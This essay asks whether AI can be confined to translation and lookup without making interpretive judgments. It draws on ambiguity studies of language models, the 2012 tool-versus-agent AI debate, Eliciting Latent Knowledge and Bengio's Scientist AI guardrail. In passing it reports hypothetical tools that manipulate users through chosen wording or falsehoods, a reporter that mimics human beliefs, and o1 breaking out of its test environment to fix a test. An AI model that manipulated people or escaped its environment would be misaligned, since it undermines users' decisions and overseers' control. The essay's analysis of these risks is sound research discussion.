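# Can AI Be Limited to Translation and Lookup Without Making Interpretive Judgments?

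## What it means to limit an AI to mechanical tasks

Institutions that want to use AI without handing it their decisions often limit it to work they regard as mechanical, such as translating a text, looking up a term or finding a reference. Many sentences can be translated without making a decision of substance, but some cannot. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two English translations of the Chinese sentence 帮助的是那个老人: "It is the old man who is getting help" and "The one who helped was the old man". Suppose a neighbour writes this sentence in a statement to a welfare office that pays an allowance to carers. The old man may have a claim to the money if he did the helping, but if he received the help, the claim belongs to someone else. A translator who has only this sentence must choose one reading, and the official who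 reads the English will see no sign of the other.

English Wikipedia now limits AI in roughly this way. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, its volunteer editors voted on 20 March 2026 to bar large language models (programs that generate text by predicting it) from writing articles. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own prose and, subject to separate guidance, to translate articles from other language editions. The rule includes a warning that even in copyediting, models can go beyond the request and change the meaning. A similar idea in AI safety theory is tool AI, an AI that computes and displays an answer and leaves action to a person.

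### Scope, judgment and value

A scoped AI is one that may perform only a listed set of tasks. Engineers can build one, within limits. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of making a model answer permitted requests and refuse everything else. Telling the model to stay on its task worked badly. In one test, it refused only 42% of requests from unfamiliar categories. A training method called Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the model's internal representation of unwanted requests, raised that to 79%. But these methods restrict which tasks the model performs, and a permitted task can still require judgment. Summarisation was permitted in these experiments, and anyone who summarises a news article decides what to leave out.

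A mechanical task is one where people believe the input determines the answer, leaving the performer nothing of substance to decide. Arithmetic is the usual example. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and machine-translation pioneer, doubted that translation was like arithmetic. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he observed that everyone knows what a correct computation is, but nobody had a serious criterion for ranking translations.

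An interpretive judgment is a choice among readings or wordings when the input allows more than one. Many of these judgments are trivial, such as choosing between "begin" and "start", which affects nobody's interests. When the options favour different people, interests or moral views, the judgment is a value-laden choice. Diplomats faced one in April 2001, after a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island. China held the crew of 24 and wanted an apology. The US ambassador, Prueher (2001), wrote in *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* that Americans were "very sorry" for the loss of the Chinese pilot and "very sorry" that the plane had landed without verbal clearance.

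Each side then issued its own Chinese version. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase* reported that the US embassy rendered "very sorry" as *feichang baoqian*, and Chinese state media as *shenbiao qianyi*, "to express a profound apology". According to Time's *How a U.S. 'Apology' Was 'Found' in Translation*, the embassy kept *baoqian* for the landing and used *wanxi*, a word for sorrow or sympathy, about the pilot. Neither side used *daoqian*, the formal apology Beijing had asked for. Sources disagree about which phrase was the stronger apology. Time described *shenbiao qianyi* as a step Washington had refused to take, while the Los Angeles Times wrote that it could hint at reservations and quoted a language expert who called it "fuzzy". Neither version is clearly a mistranslation of "very sorry", and each government had reasons to prefer its own.

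### Three claims about separation

People who claim that translation can be separated from judgment may mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

Conceptual separation is the claim that the task itself contains no interpretive judgment. For example, a forecast of light snow tonight has one French equivalent in every respect that matters to a reader. Weaver (1947) stated the idea most boldly in a letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, proposing to treat a Russian article as though it were "really written in English" and then put into code. The claim gains support when competent translators, working independently with the same text and background information, agree on everything a reader might act on, and it loses support when they disagree and no fact about the original shows who is right.

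Weather reports are good evidence for conceptual separation. Kay (1997), in *Machine Translation*, called the METEO system's work on Canadian weather bulletins a "spectacular success". He attributed such successes to sublanguages, which are restricted forms of a language with few constructions and a narrow subject, but added that nobody had worked out how to design them for other purposes. Conceptual separation therefore looks right for some classes of text, but the sentence about the old man refutes it as a claim about all of them.

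Someone who accepts that judgments occur can still defend practical separation, the claim that a system can detect the judgments in a task and hand them to a person. Such a system would stop at the sentence about the old man and ask the clerk who helped whom. Bar-Hillel described colleagues in the 1950s who wanted the machine to do "the routine chores" and a person to make the "intelligent" decisions, and noted that nobody had yet broken translation down into those two parts. In 1980, Kay proposed that the machine consult a speaker of the source language who knew the subject. To test practical separation, a researcher would count how many judgments the system catches and misses, and how often people answer its questions.

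Institutional separation is the practice of denying legal authority to a machine's output, so that someone else makes the binding judgment. A court, for example, might let clerks sort foreign documents with a machine translation but rule only on a sworn one. Several legal classifications of translation software rely on this idea. Evidence that the separation works would be officials who go back to the original and sometimes reach a different conclusion, while evidence against it would be decisions that follow the machine's wording because nobody involved can read the original. That situation may be common. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care but also in legal and police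 services. Few had any formal training in it. The paper also notes that lay users often think translation is an exact science.

### Errors and choices

An error is a fault that a better system would avoid, such as an omission, a wrong name or a reversed relation. Even a competent translator has to make choices, because the original allows several readings or wordings and every acceptable translation has to adopt one.

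In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) use the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected" to show when a translator should preserve ambiguity. The proposal could belong to either man. If the target language has an equally ambiguous pronoun, a faithful translator keeps the ambiguity. A version that assigns the proposal to Mohan is an error, however well it reads, because it adds a fact. But some languages require speakers to mark gender, number, politeness or the source of their knowledge, which forces the translator to choose when the original does not specify it. Several translations may then fit the original equally well, and an evaluator who penalises all but one is measuring conformity to a single translator's preference. Whether disambiguation is an error therefore depends on the language pair.

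*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a parallel distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge and shrinks as the model learns. Aleatoric uncertainty remains when the input is ambiguous, and even a "perfect model" could not resolve it.

"Unavoidable" has to mean unavoidable with the information at hand, because it is sometimes possible to get more. The clerk in the welfare office could telephone the neighbour. Carpuat and colleagues point out that professional translators ask their clients for a brief stating the translation's purpose and readers, so the client makes many of the choices in advance.

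Errors alone are weak evidence that translation and judgment are inseparable, just as a faulty calculator does not show that addition requires interpretation. Bar-Hillel argued that computers would never translate as well as qualified people because they could never have the necessary background knowledge. His example was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", in which *slow* may or may not apply to the protons. A physicist generally knows which is meant. Language models now routinely use this kind of knowledge, so his argument, which was about errors, no longer holds. The sentence about Ravi and Mohan is different because no amount of physics or general knowledge can establish whose proposal it was.

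An institution that measures a very low error rate has learned that its system is competent, but not how many choices the system made.

### How a language model produces a translation

A language model writes a translation piece by piece. Given the source text and an instruction, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word) as the possible next one. A selection rule then takes one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text so far, and the model calculates again until it reaches an end marker. For a source text *x* and a translation *y* made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

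P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

This procedure does not distinguish a choice between synonyms from a choice between helping and receiving help. The user normally gets one finished text without the alternatives or their probabilities. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Translation Tasks* (2025) set out to fill this gap by displaying the model's confidence. Commercial products have begun to show more. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, announced that Google Translate would offer alternative translations with advice on when to use each, starting with its apps in the US and India. The trade publication Slator, in *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026), described this as a move beyond "single-output" translation. Google presents the feature as help with tone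 and idiom, not as a warning that the original has two meanings.

Mo and colleagues revealed the hidden alternatives by asking each of several models for 50 translations of the same sentence. They compared base models, trained only on general text, with instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. The table below shows the shares for the sentence about the old man. The rows don't add up to 100% because the researchers left out poor translations and other readings.

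| Model | Base: he receives help | Base: he helps | Tuned: he receives help | Tuned: he helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 62% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 12% | 22% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68% | 14% | 100% | 0% |

A system's default is the option it takes when the input leaves the matter open. In three of the four models, tuning turned a mixture of readings into a firm default, but the models' defaults conflict. An office that upgraded from the tuned Qwen2.5-14B to the tuned Qwen3-14B would reverse its account of who helped whom without anyone on staff deciding to. This case study covers only a few sentences, and the models agree on others. Nearly all of them translated 保护的是弱者 as being about protecting the weak, the more common idea, and almost never as being about the weak protecting someone. A default that follows common usage is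 a sensible guess, but it will be wrong when the speaker meant the rarer thing.

An institution that used the spread of translations as an alarm would miss some ambiguous sentences. Mo and colleagues measured the spread with semantic entropy. They sorted the 50 translations into groups by meaning, took the share *p*ᵢ of each group, and computed −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. Fifty translations with one meaning score 0, and an even split between two meanings scores about 0.69 in natural logarithms. Ambiguous sentences scored higher on average in every model, but the difference was slight after tuning. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, averaged 0.36 for ambiguous sentences and 0.29 for unambiguous ones. On the sentence about the old man, the three models that gave a single reading every time would score exactly 0 and raise no alarm.

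Asking the models directly whether a sentence was ambiguous worked little better. The best model classified 63% of 5,712 sentences correctly when it had to answer yes or no, while a program that always answered "unambiguous" would have scored 58%. Step-by-step reasoning made the answers more balanced but did not remove the problem. Given 全部损坏的机器设备, Qwen3-32B produced both readings, "all the damaged machinery" and "completely damaged machinery", then rejected the second as less usual and reported no ambiguity. These are small open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 can detect.

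In practice, separating mechanical work from interpretation requires both detecting the questions that need judgment and having somebody answer them. *The Logovista English-Japanese Machine Translation System* (2026) describes a product with interfaces that let users mark the structure of a sentence or choose among alternative translations. The interfaces worked, but customers rarely used them, preferring fully automatic output even when it was imperfect. Kay also recorded the objection that consulting a person may cost nearly as much as having that person translate the whole text, and thought it would lose its force mainly where one document has to be translated into many languages.

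### The case for scoping

There are good arguments for keeping an AI's tasks narrow, and they hold even if translation requires judgment. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, set them out for policing. The builder of a single-purpose system has to define a correct answer in advance, which makes the error rate measurable. An auditor can then break the errors down by ethnicity, gender or age. Because the output is bounded (a match probability, for instance), people can state what the machine contributed and who is responsible for acting on it. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, make a related argument from engineering, that machine learning has yet to catch up with the practice of specifying what a system should do and verifying that it does so.

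Translation has many of these advantages. A bilingual reviewer can compare a translation with the original line by line, whereas a free-form recommendation on a benefits claim has no original to compare it with. A system that only translates also cannot approve or refuse the claim. Its wording may affect the outcome, but it makes far fewer decisions than a system that reads the file and proposes a ruling. A permitted task still involves some choices, but that is no reason to let the system make choices outside the task.

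How much easier the checking becomes depends on who does it, and automatic scores are a doubtful substitute for a bilingual reviewer. Gain and colleagues gave COMET, a widely used scoring program, good translations paired with either the wrong source sentence or the wrong reference translation. For German into English, the wrong source lowered the average score from 0.89 to 0.85, while the wrong reference lowered it to 0.43. An institution that relies on such a score is mostly checking whether a translation agrees with one earlier translator's version, including on points where that translator had to make a choice.

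METEO only translated weather reports, but many current translation tools run on general-purpose models. Relins and Birks argue that such a model's properties, including open-ended output and biases absorbed in training, carry over to any product built on it, even one whose packaging makes it look purpose-built. On their account, test results from one setting are then a much weaker guide to performance in the next. Measurable performance, which made narrow systems attractive, is therefore harder to achieve.

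## The proposal to build advanced AI as a tool

Before Relins and Birks wrote about police software, people debating far more powerful machines had already hoped that an AI would be safe if it only informed people. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his complaints was that the Institute had neglected a safer design.

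The Singularity Institute expected that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people, would act on the world to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. It hoped to work out a function "Friendly" to humanity beforehand. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 leading experts had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail without feedback and nobody could test this one first. He wanted AGI to be a tool that worked more like Google Maps.

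### Karnofsky's two definitions

Google Maps scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result can change some settings and try again. A route's score doesn't rise when the driver accepts it, so Karnofsky saw no reason for the program to "trick" anyone.

He defined a tool and an agent as two-step programs that share their first step. Given a fixed data set *D*, both calculate which action would maximise some parameter *P*. The agent then carries out that action. The tool summarises the calculation for a user, including the action itself, its likely effects along the way, and other actions that also score well. In an earlier dialogue with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, Karnofsky had sketched the procedure as a short program. In mathematical notation, the shared step is:

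*â* = argmax *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), over all *a* in *S*

For each possible action in the set *S*, *f* predicts what the action would lead to and *U* scores that prediction. Argmax then selects *â*, the action with the highest score. An agent carries out this action by running execute(*â*), while a tool only reports it by running report(*â*).

The tool computes the maximum of *P* and prints the result, but it contains no instruction to bring about a high *P* in the world. Karnofsky called it a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting anything. The tool could still misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but the user would see that option before anything happened, could ask about the alternatives, and could adjust the program and run it again. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software could work this way. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*,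 could have listed its top answers with their scores and let a person give the answer.

The Institute had discussed a similar-sounding idea, an "Oracle AI" that is confined so that it can only answer questions. Karnofsky's tool has no goals, so it doesn't need to be confined. Some objected that a tool would have to gather data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that it could treat its existing data, *D*, as fixed and recommend collecting more, just as it would recommend anything else. Others told him that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that a programmer that reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures against such people more than it needed the theory.

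### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, thought the proposal sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) asked how each part of the sketched program would work.

Yudkowsky began with the search for options, since no program can examine every action in *S*. A route planner might use weighted A-star, which guarantees only that its route is within a known factor of the best one, and details of the algorithm determine which route it returns. Searching can be hard even when a computer can work out the result of any sequence of moves exactly, as with the Rubik's Cube. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. In open-ended planning, then, the option on the screen depends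 on what the search method happens to find easily as well as on the scoring rule. The user can't tell when the search has missed a better option.

Summarizing a plan for the user is harder still. Deep Blue, the chess computer, can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced system might recommend a DNA sequence that produces a cancer-curing protein, and no human could confirm unaided that the protein folds as predicted. The natural response is to require that the user understand the plan. The program then has to model the user, predict what the user will believe after reading each possible explanation, and choose its words for their effect on those beliefs.

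Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports, with 99.999% reliability, that the patient will soon die. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost, and the report proves accurate. If the designers reward good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, the program may state a falsehood that leads the patient to do something beneficial. If they reward happiness, it may persuade the patient to take drugs.

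In the discussion underneath, he added a case closer to everyday software. Two plans would get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection, and the tool must either mention this or omit it. Every action has too many effects for a user to read them all. A user who asks about a plan's effects wants to know the ones they care about, so the program needs some account of what people care about. Karnofsky had hoped to avoid this problem by leaving out the utility function.

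Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, made the same point in *Tools versus agents*. An efficient plan for a large goal will look more like a list of laboratories to fund and emails to send than an instruction to "kill all humans", so people will depend on the summary to learn where the plan leads. In Armstrong's view, the criteria for a good summary therefore "take the place" of the agent's utility function. Designers cannot get those criteria by having people compare sample summaries, because the people would not know what was being summarised. Armstrong considered practice on toy problems and spot checks better than nothing.

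### Fixed displays and narrow tools

Karnofsky answered that the program could "print" its result with a fixed algorithm not driven by a utility function, and that a second fixed algorithm could answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" People would read the output, ask questions, alter the program if the plan looked destructive, and carry out a plan only when they were satisfied. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* made the same distinction, saying that a tool keeps the part that optimises the answer separate from the part that presents it.

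This resolves the patient's case, because a program that never scores its explanations by how people react to them does not select for frightening or seductive ones. It does not resolve the problem of the grandmother's music. A fixed printing algorithm still has to include some effects and leave out others, and whoever writes it makes that choice for every future user. Yudkowsky's argument contains one claim about manipulation, which depends on how the engineers build the display, and another about omission, which applies to any display shorter than the world it describes. The claim about omission is the one that carries over to translators and search tools.

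Karnofsky also pointed out that people can use ordinary software without understanding its calculations. The raw calculations inside Google Maps would make no sense to him, but its route map shows him what he needs to know. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a mind, and that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms whose outputs were much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that the winners had good interfaces for understanding their entry, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

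Several commenters under Armstrong's article thought his criticism didn't apply to the tools they had in mind, which were narrow and fairly transparent. One gave the example of a spam filter, which sorts mail faster and more tirelessly than any person. Engineers understand its method, even if the individual weights mean little to them. Another replied that better filters tend to be more opaque. A third described a mathematics oracle that receives axioms and a statement, looks for a proof or disproof, scores itself by 1/*T*, where *T* is the computing time used, and returns to its initial state after each run. It has no information about people, so it has nothing with which to manipulate them.

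Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to these examples. A proof is either valid or not, another program can check it, and nobody has to decide which of its consequences to mention. But this depends on the tool needing to know very little. Someone replied to the oracle's proposer that the oracle would become useful for engineering once it had some physics, and possibly dangerous once it had enough information about humans.

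Translation falls between the proof and the plan. A translation program does not search for ways to change the world, so the catastrophes in the 2012 debate are a poor guide to its risks, and a bilingual reader can check its work. However, it needs broad knowledge of the world, as Bar-Hillel saw, and it writes for people. In the notation above, *S* is the set of possible English texts and *U* measures how faithful each one is. For a weather bulletin, there may be, for all practical purposes, a single most faithful text. For the Chinese sentence about the old man, "he helped" and "he was helped" score equally well, so the program's default determines which one the reader sees.

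### Gwern's argument from competition

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would abandon tools for agents even if all these problems were solved, because agents are worth more and learn better.

The economic half starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes up a share *h* of the total time and a machine makes everything else *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

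1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If a human accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a task takes, and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, the overall speedup stays below 1/*h*, however large *k* becomes. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, while a rival with no overseer has no such limit. Customers also prefer AI that acts to AI that only advises. As Gwern puts it, people want to be at their destination, not to get good advice from Google Maps about the route.

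The human check may also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where players compete with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. But chess has an agreed measure of success, which is winning. A benefits official's job includes deciding what a fair outcome is, and a faster machine does not remove the need for that judgment.

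Gwern's more original argument is that a system that can choose its own data learns from fewer examples. On one toy problem, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε randomly chosen examples but only log(1/ε) well-chosen ones. An error rate of one in a thousand would take roughly a thousand random examples or ten well-chosen ones. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which is a tool's task, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern also argues, in what he calls a trivial proof, that an agent can do whatever a tool does and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act.

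That proof concerns ability, not safety or expense. Gwern also uses the word "action" broadly in this essay. One example is attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Attention greatly improved machine translation, but a translator that uses it still only produces text. An institution can accept every internal "action" of that kind and still refuse to let the system send emails. But a strict tool would fall behind a system that can choose new data from the internet or run experiments.

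Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to continue. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong describes another source of pressure. When someone asks a tool for the best plan for using their resources, the tool is one of those resources, so many of the best plans will involve giving it more to do.

### Actions, outputs and influence

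By this stage the participants were using "tool" for several different restrictions. An institution that limits an AI's tasks might be trying to limit what actions the AI can take, what outputs it can produce, or how much it affects human decisions.

Limits on an AI's actions are the easiest to enforce, and they are worth having. Armstrong, a critic of the tool proposal, imagined a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could carry out the plan itself, but people following it on a tool's advice would become suspicious after one or two deaths and stop.

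Limiting a system's outputs makes it easier to test, as Relins and Birks argued about match probabilities, but those outputs can still have important effects. A spam filter only labels each message as spam or not, but if nobody opens the spam folder, that label determines whether anyone reads the message.

Influence on decisions depends on the people around the system as much as on the system. One way to measure it is to change the output, hold everything else fixed, and see how much the decision changes. For the old man's carer's allowance, that would be:

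influence = P(claim granted | "he helped") − P(claim granted | "he was helped")

The program's influence may be close to 1 when an official cannot read Chinese and has no other evidence, but it is close to 0 when the official telephones the neighbour and learns the answer. The program is identical in both cases, with no power to act and the same narrow output. An institution can therefore fully restrict an AI's actions without reducing its influence.

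Google Maps affects traffic without controlling cars or traffic lights. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, and critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere blame navigation apps for making it worse. The underlying effect, Braess's paradox, is that when each driver takes the quickest available route, everyone may end up slower than if some of the routes did not exist. Karnofsky's definition leaves the decision to the user, but even when thousands of drivers choose freely and without being deceived, the display still shapes the result.

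### The direct translator

Karnofsky's tool had to put its calculation into terms that people understand, which he treated as a matter of good interface design. Nine years later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), researchers at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, made this task the centre of a research programme. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its predictor receives a camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People choose the actions whose predicted video looks good, but some sequences that lead to a stolen diamond and a tampered camera also produce good-looking videos.

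To predict the false video, the predictor must in some form have worked out that the camera would stop showing the room. The researchers want to attach a "reporter" that uses this hidden information to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened, and hope it also answers correctly where people can't.

They analyse the problem with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which, with probabilities attached. Suppose the predictor's net has variables *z*₁ to *z*ₘ and the human's has *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. The reporter they want, the direct translator, has a function *g* for each human variable:

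*h*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(*z*₁, …, *z*ₘ)

In the example, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor stores only what is at each point in space. The direct translator is about as close as any system yet described comes to only translating. It searches those points for the diamond, then checks which of the person's three descriptions fits. It adds no opinion about whether the diamond ought to be where it is.

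Training may instead produce a "human simulator", which ignores most of the predictor's variables and works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. In the simple training cases, people believe the truth, so the simulator and the direct translator give the same answers and get the same score. If the people labelling the data occasionally make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. When the camera shows a false picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond has been stolen, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

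Christiano and colleagues tried many ways of favouring the direct translator and looked for a case that would defeat each one. For instance, they considered penalising complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, the translation back into "how many people are in the room" gets longer at every stage, and eventually the simulator is simpler than the translator. They left some approaches open, including penalties for inconsistent answers across similar cases. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited solutions from the public, the Center wrote, "We don't know how to do direct translation."

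The researchers deliberately limit this work to questions that have a right answer, which they call narrow. For example, the diamond is either in the vault or not, so a reporter can be wrong about it, however hard that error is to prevent. The researchers' borderline cases show which kinds of questions this limit excludes.

One example involves people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI whose model contains viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people ask the AI whether there was miasma. "No" is correct by modern science, but it would mislead them, because they use the word for whatever makes people at a gathering fall ill together. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes, but to say no if a terrorist had poisoned the guests one by one. They add that settling the right answer would be "a philosophical rather than ML problem". The function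 *g* for miasma has no uniquely correct form, because the human variable combines several ideas (bad air, contagion, a shared cause) that are separate in the AI's model, and somebody has to choose which of them to keep. The philosopher W. V. Quine had made a much more general claim of this kind about translation between human languages.

In another case, people ask for a strawberry on a plate and the AI assembles one from scratch, which raises the question of which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. One proposed way around this is to check where the object came from. If it grew on a plant, and that plant grew from the seed of an earlier plant, the chain eventually reaches strawberries that nobody disputes. This reduces the number of ambiguous questions, and translators do something similar when they ask a client what a document is for.

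The researchers suspect that narrow questions may be enough for safety. They argue that if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. But they acknowledge that narrow answers would not reveal subtle manipulation. For example, a brilliant marketer might design a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. A truthful reporter could answer every plain factual question about those years without exposing anything the viewer would object to. The researchers tentatively suggest comparing many possible futures that look equally good beforehand, and distrusting a conclusion that the viewer reaches in only one of them. Even a perfect direct translator would therefore have to be combined with another method to protect people's decisions.

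### Services, Scientist AI and the agents of 2026

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest economic case for tool AI in 2019. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services instead of a single agent. Gwern summarises the report as arguing that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler still took concerns about agents seriously, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that their importance is "assumed, not debated". The piece also observes that anyone who can build a safe system out of tools can probably use the same methods to build an unsafe agent.

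The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts that agents are coming and wants a tool to stand guard over them. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action *a* causes various harms, and the action would go ahead only if:

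P(harm | *a*) ≤ *τ*

The threshold *τ* expresses how much risk people will tolerate. Proponents also want to use the system for research into building smarter AI safely, a task they consider especially dangerous to give to agents.

This design responds to several of the 2012 objections. A probability leaves much less room for seductive wording than a written summary of a plan. Bengio and colleagues would also keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the world, and restrict the system to counterfactual queries, which ask about hypothetical situations. They hope these measures will stop goals from emerging and prevent subtler kinds of influence on the world. However, someone still has to decide what counts as harm, including whether the grandmother's music belongs on the list. The guardrail also has enormous influence by design, because its output, which may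 be a single number, determines whether a powerful agent acts.

The 2012 positions have had mixed success as forecasts. Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", and the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 were rather like that, answering in text and leaving people to act. In a 2023 discussion titled *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing them, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving right because developers were turning them into agents as fast as they could. Gwern's prediction has since proved right, as the leading models of late 2026 work as agents, and companies build them that way largely for the reason Gwern gave. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AI companies pursue agents because it makes business sense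 and their users want them. It adds that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour whether or not anyone asks for it, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

Yudkowsky's reply has held up only in part. He expected that a program would need a formal account of what people care about before it could usefully describe a plan's effects. Language models have instead learned much of what people care about from human writing. As a participant in the 2023 discussion noted, one can ask such a model to fill a cauldron and expect it not to flood the room. A current model asked about the burning house would very likely mention the music. This weakens the claim about omission wherever people broadly agree on what matters. Where they disagree, the model still reports some effects and omits others, a pattern it learned from examples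 that no one person chose.

The design of these models is less reassuring about manipulation than Karnofsky's. His tool would calculate an answer and then print it by a fixed rule. A language model doesn't separate these steps, because the tokens it selects are both the answer and its presentation. Developers also commonly tune models on human ratings, which rewards wording that people like, a pressure that Karnofsky's fixed rule was meant to rule out.

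People in 2026 can still get a tool by taking a model that is capable of acting and withholding the means to act. This applies Gwern's "trivial proof", though he wasn't recommending that use. Wikipedia's exception for translation is one example. Google Translate has moved towards Karnofsky's second step, in which the tool also shows other options that score well, by offering alternative translations. This helps only if the model produces the alternative, and most of the tuned models that Mo and colleagues tested never produced a second reading of the sentence about the old man.

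## Quine's jungle linguist and what a translator decides

In the miasma story, somebody had to choose how to translate a word that combined several ideas. In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1960) argued that translators face a choice even with a word as plain as *rabbit*, and that no amount of evidence could settle it. If he was right, conceptual separation fails for every sentence in every language. But a choice that nobody could ever notice is unlikely to matter, and the choices that working translators worry about are more ordinary.

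### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. With no interpreter or dictionary, the linguist has only what people say and what is happening around them when they say it. A rabbit runs past, a villager says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess.

The linguist will learn little by listening alone. Suppose the language has three short sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A villager who sees a white rabbit will say only one of them, and the linguist will not learn that the other two would also have been true. The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and watch for agreement, which requires knowing the signs for yes and no. After hearing "evet" and "yok" in answer to questions, the linguist repeats the villagers' remarks back to them. The word they usually answer with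 probably means yes.

From these answers Quine built a thin but testable kind of meaning. A stimulation, σ, is a short stretch of sensory input, such as the changing pattern of light that reaches someone's eyes. The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence *S*, for one speaker at one time, is the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree:

*M*⁺(*S*) = {σ : for some σ′, the speaker would dissent from *S* after σ′ and then assent to *S* after σ}

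The change from no to yes shows that σ caused the agreement. Someone who knows that a neighbour is out tracking a giraffe will agree all day that he is, whatever is in view, so agreement alone doesn't show that σ caused it. Swapping "assent" and "dissent" gives the negative stimulus meaning, *M*⁻, and the full stimulus meaning is the pair (*M*⁺, *M*⁻). Quine defined it by stimulations instead of rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

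The linguist has translated "Gavagai" correctly as "Rabbit" if the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning, and further tests could show that they don't. (Late in life, Quine stopped requiring one person's stimulations to match another's and looked instead at how well the two communicate.) Similar tests can identify some logical words. For example, a word expresses negation if adding it to a short sentence turns agreement into disagreement and vice versa.

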